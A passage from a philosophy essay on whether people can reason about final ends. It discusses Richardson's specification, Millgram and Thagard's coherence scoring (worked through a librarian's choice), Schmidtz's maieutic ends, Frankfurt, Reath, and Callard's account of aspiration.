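Suppose filling the reading room with shelves would add 5,000 loans a year, while filling it with tables would add 3,000 visits by people who come to study or meet. Let *u* be what one extra loan contributes to serving the town, and *v* what one extra visit contributes. Shelves are better if 5,000*u* is greater than 3,000*v*, that is, if a visit is worth less than about 1.67 loans. Tables are better if it is worth more. She can use the expected utility formula to choose once she has *u* and *v*, but she can't get them from the council's request. If the council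 had a ratio in mind, she could estimate it, as Ines and Tom estimated their chances of finding company. But the council hasn't decided on one either, so there is no ratio for her to estimate.

Fehige could say of the librarian what he said of Richardson's politician, that she discovered an end she had all along. He remarks that whether we accept instrumentalism about ends depends on how rich our notion of an end is, and his own is rich enough to allow this reply. The reply may be true of her, but she might also have pictured both libraries fully, been equally pleased by either, and still thought it worth asking which would serve the town better.

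Instrumentalists who count specification as a choice of means anyway can still say that all practical reasoning serves some end the person already has, and they need only one kind of reasoning to explain it. They can explain what goes wrong when the librarian cares only about the borrowing figures, since she no longer serves the end she started with. They can also still deny that reason could have led her to care about the town in the first place. Richardson's definition is compatible with that denial, because there has to be an end before anyone can specify it.

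Instrumentalists give up most of what made their view controversial if they count specifying an end as choosing a means. Russell held that reason has nothing to do with choosing ends. But suppose the student who wanted a happy life concludes, after much thought, that hers will be a life in music, and from then on she plays for the sake of playing. If instrumentalists say she has chosen a means, they accept that people can reason their way to something they pursue for its own sake, and they disagree with Wiggins mainly about what to call it. It also becomes hard to say what their view rules out, since almost any conclusion about what to live for can be described as a means to living well.

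Richardson considers the complaint that showing we can deliberate about ends is a "purely verbal victory", because someone could accept it and still deny that changing our ends by specifying them can be rational. The librarian could have chosen between shelves and tables by tossing a coin, and the result would still have met all four of his conditions. To show that she reasoned her way to the tables, we would have to say what counted in their favour. In his doctoral dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), Richardson proposes that a specification is supported by how well it fits with all her other ends.

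## What makes one specification better than another

If the librarian can only toss a coin to choose between shelves and tables, she is doing what philosophers call picking, which means taking one option without any reason to prefer it. Picking is a sensible way to choose between two identical tins of soup. But if all people can do is pick when they make a vague end definite, specification is no evidence that they reason about ends.

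In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning*, Richardson describes explicit reasoning as "responsibly conducted thinking" that aims at a well-supported answer to a well-defined question. The librarian's question, whether shelves or tables would make this a better library, is fairly well defined, but she still needs something that could support one answer over the other.

### Fit with other ends

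In *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, Richardson proposes choosing the specification that best fits one's other ends. To do this, the librarian has to notice what her other ends are, since she isn't aware of all of them at once. Richardson thinks a trained eye for the situation helps. When she sees the teenagers at the bus station, she realises that she wants them to have somewhere to go. Tables, unlike shelves, would serve that aim, so she now has a reason to choose them that tossing the coin would not have provided.

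So far she has only taken one more aim into account. In Richardson's proposal, any of her ends can also change along the way, including those she uses to judge the others. Suppose she has always loved a silent reading room for its own sake. People can't meet in silence, so she could give up the meeting place. Or she could decide that silence until noon is enough, revising her old aim to fit the new one.

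The librarian doesn't need a highest principle to do this. According to Garver's review of Richardson's *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends* (1994), Richardson denies that our firmest judgements about what is good have to be the most general ones. She may be surer that these teenagers should have a warm place to work than she is of any theory about what libraries are for. She also has no principle that determines when to stop deliberating. Richardson says the "sovereign deliberator" decides when the argument is over.

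This proposal owes a great deal to reflective equilibrium, a method that the philosopher Nelson Goodman first described for rules of inference. We amend a rule if it licenses an inference we are unwilling to accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend. John Rawls used the same method to work out principles of justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* defines it as the mutual adjustment of principles and judgements in light of relevant argument and theory. In the narrow version, a person looks for principles that match her initial judgements and changes those judgements only slightly. In the wide version, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and her other relevant beliefs, and she may end up with very different views. Richardson treats ends in much the same way.

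But it isn't clear what "fit" means. Millgram (2014), in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, points out that a set of views can be in equilibrium without being coherent. A political party may adjust one part of its platform to keep one faction from leaving and another part to keep a second faction. In the end nobody wants further changes, but nobody would expect the platform to be coherent.

### Scoring a plan

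Millgram and Thagard (1996), in *Deliberative coherence*, tried to make the idea exact enough for a computer to use. They argue that the right plan is often the more coherent one. They had already presented the theory in *Inference to the Best Plan* (1995), which begins with a joke about an expert on decision theory who can't decide whether to accept a job offer from Harvard. When a friend asks why he doesn't just calculate his expected utility, he objects that this decision is serious.

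On their theory, aims and actions cohere when one helps achieve another, and are incoherent when it is hard or impossible to have both. Plans that need many actions are less coherent than simple ones. People accept or reject aims at the same time as actions, so someone may finish deliberating with fewer aims than she started with. In the expected utility formula, by contrast, the utilities are fixed before the calculation begins.

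Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997), in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, give a general definition that covers this theory and many others. A coherence problem has a finite set of elements, which here are aims and actions. Some pairs of elements have a positive link because they fit together, and others have a negative link because they conflict. Each link has a weight, which is its strength. To solve the problem, we divide the elements into an accepted set and a rejected set:

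- A positive link is satisfied if both elements are accepted or both are rejected.
- A negative link is satisfied if one element is accepted and the other is rejected.

A division's score, *W*, is the sum of the weights of the links it satisfies. The most coherent division is the one with the highest *W*.

Suppose the librarian is considering two aims, more borrowing and a meeting place, and two actions, buying new titles and opening in the evenings. New titles would bring in borrowers, so the link between new titles and borrowing is positive with a weight of 3. A meeting place needs evening hours, because most people are at work or school during the day, so that link is positive with a weight of 4. Money spent on new titles can't be spent on evening hours, so the link between those two actions is negative with a weight of 2.

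| What she accepts | Borrowing and new titles (+3) | Meeting place and evening hours (+4) | New titles and evening hours (−2) | *W* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowing and new titles | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| Meeting place and evening hours | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| All four | 3 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| None | 3 | 4 | 0 | 7 |

The first plan earns 4 points for a meeting place she has rejected because she has also rejected the evening hours, and it would be incoherent to pay staff to stay late for a meeting place she didn't want. Trying to do everything scores worse than either plan because she would be spending the same money twice.

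The two plans tie at 9. Suppose we add the aim of giving the teenagers somewhere to go. We treat this aim as settled, so that she accepts it whatever else she does, and give it a positive link of 1 to the meeting place. The plan with the meeting place and evening hours satisfies the new link and scores 10. The plan with borrowing and new titles stays at 9, and accepting everything scores 8. The meeting place therefore wins, and she can explain the choice by pointing to the aim it serves.

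It matters that the new aim is settled, because if she could reject it, she could also score 10 by choosing borrowing and new titles and dropping both the teenagers and the meeting place. In every problem of this kind, swapping the accepted and rejected sets leaves each satisfied link satisfied, so *W* doesn't change. A plan and its exact opposite therefore get the same score unless some elements have priority. For the same reason, the first two plans would tie even if the link between the meeting place and evening hours had a weight of 40.

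Thagard and Verbeurgt call a problem "pure" if no element has priority, and "discriminating" if some elements do but can still lose. Thagard and Millgram use the discriminating kind. Their program gives priority to goals a person wants for reasons other than coherence, such as biological need or upbringing. This is weaker than settling a goal outright, because the program can still reject a goal that fits badly with the rest.

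### What the score leaves out

Each link joins only two elements, so Thagard and Verbeurgt's definition can't represent a conflict that arises only among three or more, as they acknowledge. The librarian might be able to afford any two of new titles, evening hours and the children's story hour, but not all three. No two of these conflict, so there is no negative link to draw.

The score also doesn't measure whether one aim specifies another. It would be calculated the same way if the librarian were choosing between running a library and opening a bar. She needs something like Richardson's definition to determine which options would still count as serving the town, and can then use the score to compare them. Thagard and Millgram admit that the program doesn't explain where new goals come from either. The librarian, for example, had to see the teenagers before she could add them to the problem.

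Richardson would probably not have wanted a formula. Garver quotes his remark that practical reasoning "cannot be usefully formalized as having a 'logic' of its own". The model is one way to make the idea of fit precise, so objections to it need not apply to Richardson's view.

### Why the best plan is hard to find

The librarian can find the best plan by checking every division. Four elements have 2⁴ = 16 divisions, but 100 elements have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰, which is too many for any computer to check.

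Thagard and Verbeurgt show that a fast general method for finding the most coherent division is unlikely to exist. Their proof uses MAX CUT, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many connections as possible run between the groups. They turn any MAX CUT problem into a coherence problem by making each connection a negative link. A fast method for solving coherence problems would therefore solve MAX CUT quickly, along with thousands of other problems for which nobody has a fast general method. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

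Fast methods can find a division that scores close to the maximum. Thagard and Verbeurgt show that one such method always finds a division with at least 87.8% of the maximum score. They also compared this method with the kind of network their own programs use, which has no such guarantee, and the two gave equivalent results except in how they handled ties.

A plan can score almost as high as the best plan and be nothing like it. The librarian's maximum is 10, so she is guaranteed a score of only 8.78. The plan with borrowing and new titles clears that with a 9, yet it is the opposite of the best plan in everything except the aim she had already settled. Millgram remarks that having to settle for the second-best or third-best theory matters more in some domains than in others, and it matters a good deal when someone is about to refit a reading room.

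Going through the librarian's aims one at a time won't necessarily help. Suppose she begins by accepting more borrowing. She then accepts new titles, because they bring in borrowers, and rejects evening hours, because they compete with new titles. Finally, she rejects the meeting place, because accepting it would add 1 to her score for helping the teenagers but subtract 4 for having a meeting place that is shut in the evenings. Her score is now 9, and changing her mind about any one of the four elements would lower it. She would have to change all four at once to reach 10.

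People do seem sensitive to order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 2015 study in which Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order and wording of moral problems affected professional philosophers' judgements, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. A deliberator who knows this can at least start again from a different aim and see whether she reaches the same conclusion.

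A person who could always find the most coherent plan might still not want to follow it. The dissertation *Practical Reasoning Through Coherent Goal Specification* (2001) warns that a small change in circumstances can radically change which plan is most coherent. If a church opened a youth club across the road, the teenagers would have somewhere else to go, and the librarian's two plans would tie again. Any slight advantage for new titles would then decide the matter, and she would have to throw out her tables. A sensible person sticks with a plan through changes like this, partly because other people have come to rely on it. We could add links to the model for the drawbacks of switching plans, but then she also has to decide how much weight stability deserves.

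### Coherent but worthless ends

A person's ends can fit together completely and still not be worth pursuing. A miser who has given up his friends because they cost money, lives in one room, and reads only share prices could have no conflicting aims, while a woman with children, a job and an allotment has to give something up every week. Thagard and Verbeurgt suggest measuring coherence by dividing the weight of the satisfied links by the weight of all the links. By this measure, the miser would score 1 and the woman would score lower.

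Critics make the same complaint about reflective equilibrium, which they say could produce only a coherent fiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses someone who starts with the firm conviction that killing at random is morally required. If he were calm and well informed and had nothing to gain, the standard account would have to count this conviction among his considered judgements.

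Defenders reply that wide reflective equilibrium requires much more than consistency. The miser would have to consider what other people find in friendship and whether he gave up his friends for good reasons or out of fear. The philosopher Catherine Elgin points out that beliefs may support one another only because someone has ignored whatever counts against them. The miser's life may well be consistent for the same reason.

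That reply works against a miser who has never thought about it, but another miser might consider all of this carefully and still want only money. The Encyclopedia compares someone unshakeably committed to random killing with a scientist unshakeably committed to creationism. Both could follow a good procedure and reach unreasonable conclusions. This seems right, but it means that fit alone cannot justify a set of ends. Some of the ends or judgements must have some support apart from how well they fit with the rest.

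In science, Thagard and Verbeurgt give priority to the results of observation and experiment. They have some confidence that a coherent scientific theory describes the world, because the world partly causes those results. They concede that justifying such confidence is a more serious problem in ethics, where it isn't obvious what could play the part of observation.

### Where the weights come from

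The meeting place won because of a link with a weight of 1. Suppose the librarian also has a settled aim of looking after the library's oldest readers, who want new novels. If this aim has a positive link with a weight of 2 to new titles, the plan with borrowing and new titles scores 11, and the meeting place still scores 10. Whoever chooses the weights therefore seems to choose the plan. The librarian had the same problem when she tried to work out how many loans a visit was worth.

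Howard's case shows that such choices can change the recommendation. Thagard and Millgram gave their program three goals that Howard wanted for their own sake: scientific understanding, a happy family and his own happiness. Comfort counted only as a way of making him and his family happy, and the program recommended taking the job. When they marked his own and his family's comfort as desirable in itself, it recommended staying where he was. Howard presumably couldn't decide because he didn't know how much comfort should matter to him.

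*Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) makes a related criticism of medical ethics, where many writers start from four principles: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and being just. To apply these principles, people have to specify them and weigh them against each other when they conflict. The paper argues that both steps must appeal to what is good or bad for human beings, and so require a theory of the good, which the four principles don't supply.

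Part of the objection can be answered. Some of the weights describe causes and effects, such as how much evening hours would help a meeting place, and the librarian can find these out. Thagard and Millgram also say that the pattern of links matters more than the numbers, since people rarely know the numbers. But the librarian can't learn how much the teenagers should count relative to the oldest readers by studying causes. She has to judge that, and she can examine the judgement later by treating other things as settled, as the violinist did with her music and her family.

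So her reasons for choosing tables depend on concerns that she hasn't examined on this occasion. They are still reasons, whereas choosing by coin toss would have given her none. Another librarian who began with different concerns might therefore reason equally well and choose shelves. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon says that if two people using reflective equilibrium reach conflicting views and we can't fault either, we should conclude that both views may be justified. He regards this as pluralism, not relativism, because it can be an objective fact that two views are equally well supported.

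An instrumentalist can accept nearly all of this. The librarian broke the tie by appealing to something she already wanted, which Fehige's version of instrumentalism allows. Her change of mind about silence is harder for an instrumentalist to accept, because she revised something she loved for its own sake, but she still did so for the sake of other things she cared about. Reasoning by fit shows that no particular end has to stay fixed, but not that a person could reason her way to an end without relying on any of her other ends.

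### Specifying an end or giving it up

Garver describes two ways in which ends change in Richardson's account. A person can specify an end, as when someone who wants his country to be secure comes to want to act courageously for its own sake, which is a version of the goal that he can achieve himself. A person can also drop an end, as Charlene did when she gave up medicine for law. Garver counts both as deliberation about ends, which seems right, since someone who drops an end may have excellent reasons.

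Problems arise when a person does the second but believes she is doing the first. Suppose the council cuts the librarian's budget. She tells herself that a better library is a more efficient one, then that an efficient library doesn't need to open on Saturdays, and finally that the people who came on Saturdays weren't really readers. Each step fits well with her wish to balance the books and stay on good terms with the council. Judging specifications by fit may even encourage this, because the easiest way to remove a conflict is to give up the more demanding aim.

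The model allows the same thing. Suppose the aim of helping the teenagers is no longer settled and has a head start of only ½, while more borrowing has a head start of 1. She scores 10½ if she accepts the meeting place, evening hours and the teenagers' aim, but 11 if she accepts borrowing and new titles and drops the aim of helping the teenagers. Dropping that aim may be the right decision, but it isn't a better way of helping the teenagers.

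Richardson's second condition is one safeguard, because whatever achieves the new end must also achieve the old one. Paulo notes that ethicists value specification because it is meant to keep a theory's later applications firmly connected to its foundations. But the condition can't prevent someone from keeping the words "serve the town better" while quietly lowering her standard for what counts as doing so.

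Norman Daniels, who developed wide reflective equilibrium after Rawls, proposed another safeguard, which is that the background theories supporting a principle must rest on more than the judgements the principle was meant to fit. Otherwise they give the principle no further support. The librarian may be right that the Saturday visitors weren't really readers, but if she believes it only because she wants to close on Saturdays, it can't also be a reason for closing.

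This test is difficult to apply to oneself. Millgram discusses Menachem Fisch and Yitzhak Benbaji's suggestion that we can hear the criticisms of someone we trust as if they were our own. A colleague who had worked with the librarian for years might ask her whether she would have called this a better library before the cuts.

### Learning from experience what matters

Millgram helped build the most precise theory of fit, but he now thinks reflective equilibrium works only in a few areas. His best example is grammar, where a linguist asks native speakers which sentences sound right, writes rules that agree with most of their answers, and overrules the speakers in a few cases. This works because people use a language to communicate, so its rules can't be very different from what most of its speakers think they are.

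He gives a similar explanation of why reflective equilibrium suited Rawls, who wanted political institutions that would be stable even though citizens disagree about how to live. Such institutions have to seem reasonable to the citizens, and the method tends to produce principles that do.

Nothing similar protects a person from being wrong about what is worth pursuing. The miser's ends can seem reasonable to him all his life, even though pursuing them wastes it. Millgram also says that equilibrium is hard to make concrete enough to use in deliberation. He takes up this problem in his 2008 chapter on specificationism, the view that practical reasoning consists of making vague ends and rules definite. He even proposes treating equilibrium as a warning that, when all your views agree with one another, it may be time to try out some that don't.

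His alternative is practical induction, which means learning from experience what matters and generalising from it. In an interview, *Practical Rationality and Division of Labor*, he says that adults learn what matters by being disappointed or pleasantly surprised. When he took up philosophy, he thought the point was to solve problems so that others could build on the solutions. The solutions never lasted, because other philosophers took them apart. But by doing philosophy he learned that trying to solve the problems and taking apart other people's solutions was enormously rewarding, because he came to understand the problems better.

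A large aim can disappoint after years of effort, so Millgram recommends finding the parts most likely to disappoint and trying those first. Before refitting the room, the librarian could put six tables in a corner and stay open late on Tuesdays for two months. She would learn how many people came, which is a fact about causes. She might also watch a retired plumber explain geometry to a girl he had never met and realise that this was worth more than she had imagined. Or she might find that the evenings went as planned but wonder why she had wanted them.

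Millgram contrasts this with both instrumentalism and specificationism. He complains that instrumentalists assume wanting something is enough to make it important, so nobody needs to check whether it is. That would suit a migrating bird, which needs only a desire to fly south in time for winters that come at the same time every year. But people change occupations and invent new ones, and they couldn't have been born with the goals these require. Specificationists, he says, start with a loosely specified end or rule and ask how to make it more specific.

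This is a little unfair to Wiggins, who thinks people have to study their situation before they can specify an end well. The librarian's week of walking around the town was already a way of finding out what mattered. But practical induction adds a test after the decision. If she finds the Tuesday evenings unrewarding, that counts against her plan even if it fits with everything else she wants. Experience could then test ends somewhat as observation tests scientific theories, and an evening with an old friend might give the miser a reason to change.

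It is less clear what such experiences are evidence of. Millgram's dissertation *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning* treats pleasure as a way of finding out which things are desirable in themselves. An instrumentalist like Fehige would say that the librarian's pleasure only shows her what she wanted all along. Pleasure can also mislead, as it can in gambling, and the miser might be bored by his old friend because he has forgotten how to talk to people. To tell a misleading experience from a revealing one, he would have to compare it with others and with what he already believes about friendship, so he still needs some judgements of fit.

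Some ends are also hard to try out in parts. A couple wondering whether to have children can look after a nephew for a week and learn something about noise and lost sleep, but they won't learn much about what it is like to love a child of their own.

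## Adopting a final end one did not have before

Specification starts from an end that someone already holds. The librarian, for example, was trying to serve the town before she decided what that meant. Specification therefore can't explain how people come to pursue, for its own sake, something they never cared about before. A man who had no interest in birds at thirty, for instance, may spend every weekend watching them at fifty.

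It is harder to see how he could have adopted this end by reasoning. If he took up birdwatching for the sake of something else, such as company, it looks like a means and not a final end. If he took it up for the sake of nothing else, he seems to have had no reason to start.

### Kate becomes a surgeon

Schmidtz imagines Kate, a teenager who wants a career but has no idea which one. Eventually she settles on surgery, goes to medical school, and comes to pursue surgery for its own sake.

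He calls Kate's teenage goal a maieutic end, an end that a person achieves by acquiring other ends. The word refers to midwifery, a common comparison for Socrates's way of drawing out what his students already half knew. Having someone to love is another such end. A person achieves it when she comes to love somebody in particular and wants to make him happy for his own sake.

A maieutic end is achieved once one has chosen another end, whereas a vague end, which may look similar, still has to be pursued after it is specified. Someone who wants exercise, for example, still has to exercise after choosing a form of it. Kate's aim was to settle on a career, and she achieves it as soon as she settles on surgery. She then has surgery to learn, but she won't need to look for a career again unless she gives surgery up.

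Schmidtz responds to the difficulty about reasons by distinguishing between choosing an end and pursuing it. Kate chose surgery as a means of settling on a career, but it doesn't follow that she now operates on people for that purpose, since she has already settled on one. Schmidtz also imagines that he cultivated a love of writing because it would help him get a job at a research university. If that reason for writing could never change, he would have no wish to write after he retired, which he finds implausible.

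A Kate who became a surgeon only for prestige would lose her reason to go on if she stopped caring about prestige. In the original case, her wish to settle on a career also disappears, because she has fulfilled it, but her devotion to surgery remains.

A critic might say that Kate still wants to have a career and that surgery still serves that wish. Schmidtz replies that people can value something without pursuing it. He values his car while it is safely parked on a hill, but he would pursue it only if the brake failed. Similarly, Kate can be glad to have a career while pursuing only the goals that make it up.

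The objection is more serious if Kate's underlying aim is to have things to live for, because she may never have enough of them and may pursue everything else for the sake of that aim. Schmidtz answers by imagining that her husband dies in a car accident. If she had been devoted to him only as something to live for, she ought to start looking for a replacement, but she can't, because she had come to live for him in particular. This answer is convincing for devotion to a husband, but less so for a man who takes up a new hobby every spring, since he may well just want something to do.

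### Three models

Kate's choice of surgery made sense because she wanted a career, but we can also ask why she should want one. Schmidtz thinks settling on a career, like choosing a spouse or a cause, is one way of finding something to live for. He gives three models of what might justify that wider aim.

1. In the first model, nothing does. People just have the aim of finding something to live for, and it justifies their choice of other final ends.
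2. In the second model, the aim serves survival. Having things to live for strengthens a person's will to live and so improves her chances of surviving. People simply start out wanting to survive.
3. In the third model, survival also acquires a justification. Kate has to stay alive to practise surgery and to be with her husband, so these ends give her a reason to survive.

Schmidtz goes beyond the second model because the will to live varies in strength, depending partly on what people choose to do. He also thinks this desire is unusual in that it tends to lead people to preserve it. Ulysses ties himself to the mast because he expects the Sirens to take away his desire to survive, whereas if he expected to lose his desire for broccoli, he would plan to eat something else. People protect the desire to survive less dramatically by finding things to live for.

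The third model is circular: Kate should take up surgery because it will help her survive, and she should survive so that she can do surgery. Schmidtz argues that the circle isn't vicious, because its links are empirical claims that could be false. For example, it could turn out that having things to live for does nothing for people's will to live. The links also hold at different times. At eighteen, Kate's wish to live gives her a reason to find a career, and at forty her career gives her a reason to live. Schmidtz says that a starting point can be like a launching pad, which a rocket leaves behind, rather than a building's foundation.

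The difference in timing answers the charge that Kate's ends justify themselves, but it also shows that the loop establishes little. At eighteen she wanted to live and had no further reason for wanting it. At forty her surgery gives her a reason to live, but she pursues surgery for its own sake. Her wish to live explains why it made sense to *choose* surgery but adds nothing to her reasons for *pursuing* it. So her reasons for what she does at forty still stop at a final end, as Aristotle said chains of reasons must. Schmidtz has explained how it can be sensible to acquire such an end.

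A worthless end could also give someone a reason to stay alive and require him to stay alive to pursue it. A miser's money gives him something to live for, and he has to stay alive to keep hoarding it.

Schmidtz can still criticise the miser, because some ends give people more to live for than others. He thinks a good end feels important, suits the person's abilities, and is difficult without being overwhelming. Kate loves playing jazz guitar, but her friends find her playing intolerable, so it can't give her the sense of competence that surgery does. People who build model ships would lose interest if assembling one took only a moment. Someone who lives to get high becomes less able to pursue anything, and other people stop depending on him, which removes one of the main things that make a life feel important. A chess grandmaster may be completely satisfied because his devotion to chess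 has weakened his capacity to care about anything else. We can say that he has less to live for than he could have had, and the same may be true of the miser.

### Whether this is still instrumentalism

Schmidtz rejects Russell's claim that reason has nothing to do with choosing ends, but keeps Russell's idea of what reasoning is. He says he relies only on ordinary means-end reasoning and wants to complete the instrumentalist picture, not replace it. Amelia's other ends gave her a reason to drop a final end, and Schmidtz shows that other ends can also give a person a reason to adopt one.

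Schmidtz claims only that final ends can be rational as choices, not as ends in themselves. Suppose a rich uncle promises Kate a fortune if she comes to love surgery for its own sake. She has an excellent reason to try, but the money is no evidence that surgery is worth loving. Wanting something to live for is a much better motive than wanting the money, but it too is a reason for *having* the end. Schmidtz says an end gives a person something to live for to the extent that pursuing it makes her feel she is doing something important. If Kate wrongly believed that her operations helped people, they would give her just as much to live for until she learned the truth.

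His standards also give an odd reason to criticise the madman who wants to start a nuclear war. The end is a poor one because the madman can achieve it by pressing a button, which leaves him with nothing to do. That criticism would not apply if starting the war took him thirty years of difficult and absorbing work.

When none of the available ends stands out, Schmidtz thinks it is rational to pick one and hope to grow into it, just as someone who needs a car should eventually buy one even if no model is clearly best. Kate may therefore have a strong reason to choose a career without having any particular reason to choose surgery.

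### Frankfurt: caring comes first

Schmidtz draws on Harry Frankfurt's 1992 essay *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (Frankfurt 2009). Frankfurt argues that final ends matter partly because of the activity they call for. He compares a person who does a great deal of good just by pressing a button with one who pursues a smaller good through complex and varied work, and he thinks the second life is more meaningful. In a later book, *The Reasons of Love*, he takes up Aristotle's point that desire would be empty without final ends, explaining that our activity would then always be unfinished.

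Moran (2007), in *Review Essay on The Reasons of Love*, points out that parents and musicians never finish what they do, yet they needn't find it empty. People can also pursue something for its own sake without caring much about it, as a half-hearted tennis player does, so having final ends is not enough to make a life meaningful.

In *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) also claims that nobody can choose final ends without already caring about something. His argument starts from the idea of importance. A thing is important only if it makes an important difference, since trivial differences don't count. To know whether that difference is important, we have to ask what further difference it makes, and so on. Frankfurt thinks we can stop only at something we actually care about. Someone who set aside everything he cared about, in order to ask impartially what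 was worth caring about, would have no way to begin.

Frankfurt uses "caring" to mean more than wanting. A man may want to flick away a crumb and not mind if the desire passes, but if he cares about something, he wants to keep wanting it. Love is a kind of caring that people can't start or stop at will, and nothing can substitute for what they love, just as no one else could replace Kate's husband for her. Frankfurt believes that our final ends come from love, and that love gives us reasons without being based on any. Children ordinarily seem valuable to their parents because their parents love them, not the other way around.

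Frankfurt says that anyone who really had the preference in Hume's scratched-finger example would be a lunatic, even if they had made no mistake in logic. Their will would be defective, because they would be ready to do something the rest of us could not bring ourselves to do. Frankfurt can therefore call an end irrational, which instrumentalists cannot, but he accepts that we couldn't argue such a person out of it.

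Frankfurt's account of survival conflicts with Schmidtz's third model. Williams wrote that a person's projects give him his reason for living. Frankfurt thinks this is true only of people who are seriously depressed. The rest of us, he says, love living, and we look for projects because we will go on living and don't want to be bored. If a retired man with no plans jumps out of the way of a bus, we don't need to cite a project to explain why. Schmidtz can accept this and still say that projects strengthen the will to live. But if Kate at forty also loves living for its own sake, she has not left the launching pad behind, and she still has an end for which she has no further reason.

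Moran agrees with Frankfurt that we have to start from what we care about, but he denies that we are therefore stuck with it. A scientist also starts from beliefs she has not yet justified, and she may later give some of them up. People can't love at will, but that doesn't prevent them from reasoning about what to love, since they can't believe at will either and they plainly reason about what to believe. This seems right, and it fits the violinist, who questioned her music and her family life in turn. Schmidtz adds that people gradually reshape what they care about through their habits and choices.

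### The Kantian view: setting an end as an act of reason

Immanuel Kant thought that nobody could have an end without making it her own. In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, he argues that other people can force me to do things that serve their ends but can't force me to have an end. A kidnapper who has been shot in the leg might force Kate to remove the bullet, but he can't force her to care whether he recovers.

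Kant held that reason requires everyone to have certain ends, including their own perfection and the happiness of others. It doesn't require anyone to become a surgeon or learn Italian. In *Setting Ends for Oneself through Reason*, Reath calls ends like these discretionary and asks what reason contributes to them. Kant scholars disagree about this. Jens Timmermann reads Kant as saying that inclination supplies such ends, while reason finds the means and rejects any end that is immoral. On that reading, Kant comes close to instrumentalism about everything except morality. Reath defends a larger role for reason, whether or not Kant would have accepted it.

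Reath divides the setting of an end into evaluation and commitment. Suppose a woman finds spoken Italian beautiful, and this strikes her as a reason to learn the language, but she has not yet judged whether it is a good one. Following the philosopher Thomas Hill, Reath says that she should ask whether she could justify the choice to herself now and later, and whether she would be satisfied with what it made of her. She should also give some weight to what other people think of the end. If the beauty of Italian still seems a reason after all this, it is a good reason. Reath thinks that surviving such scrutiny is what makes a reason good, rather than evidence that it was good already.

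This sounds circular. Reath explains what is worthwhile in terms of the woman's satisfaction, but she would presumably be satisfied with learning Italian only if she thought it worthwhile. He replies that the rules of the scrutiny determine how much weight each consideration deserves, though he admits that arguing for this is "a tall order". He also allows that a criminal's ends might pass the scrutiny, if other people could see skill or courage in his crimes. Morality would then have to rule out those ends separately.

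Reath thinks that someone who has committed herself to learning Italian has an additional reason to pursue it, much as a promise gives a person a reason to do what she promised. Not feeling like going to class one day isn't a good enough reason to stay at home. If she has lost interest altogether, she may have a good reason to give up Italian, but until she gives it up she ought to go to class.

David Sobel, in *Instrumental Rationality: Not Dead Yet*, warns against saying that adopting an end automatically gives someone a reason to pursue it. If it did, nobody could adopt an end that they had no reason to pursue. Reath would answer that commitment only rules out certain excuses for not learning Italian, without adding to the merits of learning it. Korsgaard goes further and claims that rational choice makes its object good. Reath rejects this because a rational choice has to respond to something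 already good about the object.

Committing to an end takes much less time than coming to care about it. Justin White, in the Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy (2023), describes Samantha, who has decided to stop apologising when she has done nothing wrong. She already thinks of herself as someone who stands her ground, but whenever people get angry, it still seems to her that an apology is needed.

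### Callard: reasons one only partly grasps

Agnes Callard's book *Aspiration* (2018) is about that slower process. She defines aspiration as "the rational process by which we work to care about" something new. According to a review in The Philosophers' Magazine, she opposes the view that people transform themselves by a single decision. Thomason, reviewing the book, describes how Callard applies this to becoming a parent. People watch other people's children, imagine what having their own would be like, and try to learn about it. There may be a moment when a couple say "let's go for it", but it comes partway through a longer change.

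Callard's main example is a student in a music appreciation class. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, calls her Jane and contrasts her with Brad, who wants only a good grade. Jane wants a good grade too, but she would refuse any way of getting one that didn't also help her appreciate music. She doesn't appreciate music much yet, and has to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony. She also can't say to her own satisfaction what she hopes to get from the class.

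Jane's reason is hard to state. She would overstate her love of music if she said that she listens because music is valuable in itself, and she would sound like Brad if she said that she listens for the grade. Callard proposes that Jane acts on a "proleptic" reason, a single reason with two sides. One side is whatever appeals to her now. In remarks published by Leiter Reports (2018), a philosophy blog, Callard says that this can be slightly embarrassing, such as the fact that people Jane admires are taking the class. The other side is the value of music, which Jane will understand properly only when she has become the person she is trying to be.

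Kate wanted a career, and many careers would have satisfied her, but Jane wants to love music in particular, though she can't yet say what is so good about it. Suppose a drug would make her love the noise of a vacuum cleaner as much as she hopes to love Schubert. If she only wanted something to love, the drug would be as good as the class. She would presumably refuse it, because she thinks there is something in Schubert to appreciate.

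Katsafanas doubts that we need a new kind of reason to explain any of this. He used to hate running, but he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and being challenged, and he set out to enjoy running. It became less unpleasant as he got fitter. He also discovered new things to like about it, such as the sense of control over his fatigue. He had enough reason to run at every stage, though his reasons changed. Callard is right that a single weak desire can't explain why someone would try to strengthen it, but people have many desires at once.

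He also argues that reasons often do not simply add up. A good tennis player wants to win, but against opponents who might beat him. He could make the game harder by putting stones in his socks, or win easily by playing against children, but neither would satisfy him. We can understand him without a theory of two-sided reasons. Finally, Katsafanas says that people rarely understand their goals completely. Jane can say that music seems valuable to her and that people she respects value it, which is enough to make her actions intelligible.

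These objections make it doubtful that proleptic reasons are a special kind of reason, but they don't show that Jane failed to reason her way to a new end. Katsafanas came to run for its own sake, partly because of things about running that he hadn't known when he started. If those things are reasons to run, and not just causes of his enjoyment, he too found reasons for a new final end. His account resembles Millgram's practical induction. Callard adds that someone can act on a value she only vaguely understands.

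A vague idea can also be wrong. According to *The Point* magazine, the philosopher Kate Manne complains that Callard champions aspiration without accounting for the harmful things also called aspiration. A boy who wants to join a gang may admire its members, sense something fine about their ruthlessness, and work hard to become ruthless himself. His reasons have the same two sides as Jane's, so reasons of this form do not show that a new end is worth adopting.

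### What has to be in place first

Each account requires something to be in place before a person can adopt a new final end, but the accounts differ over whether the new end has to serve that thing.

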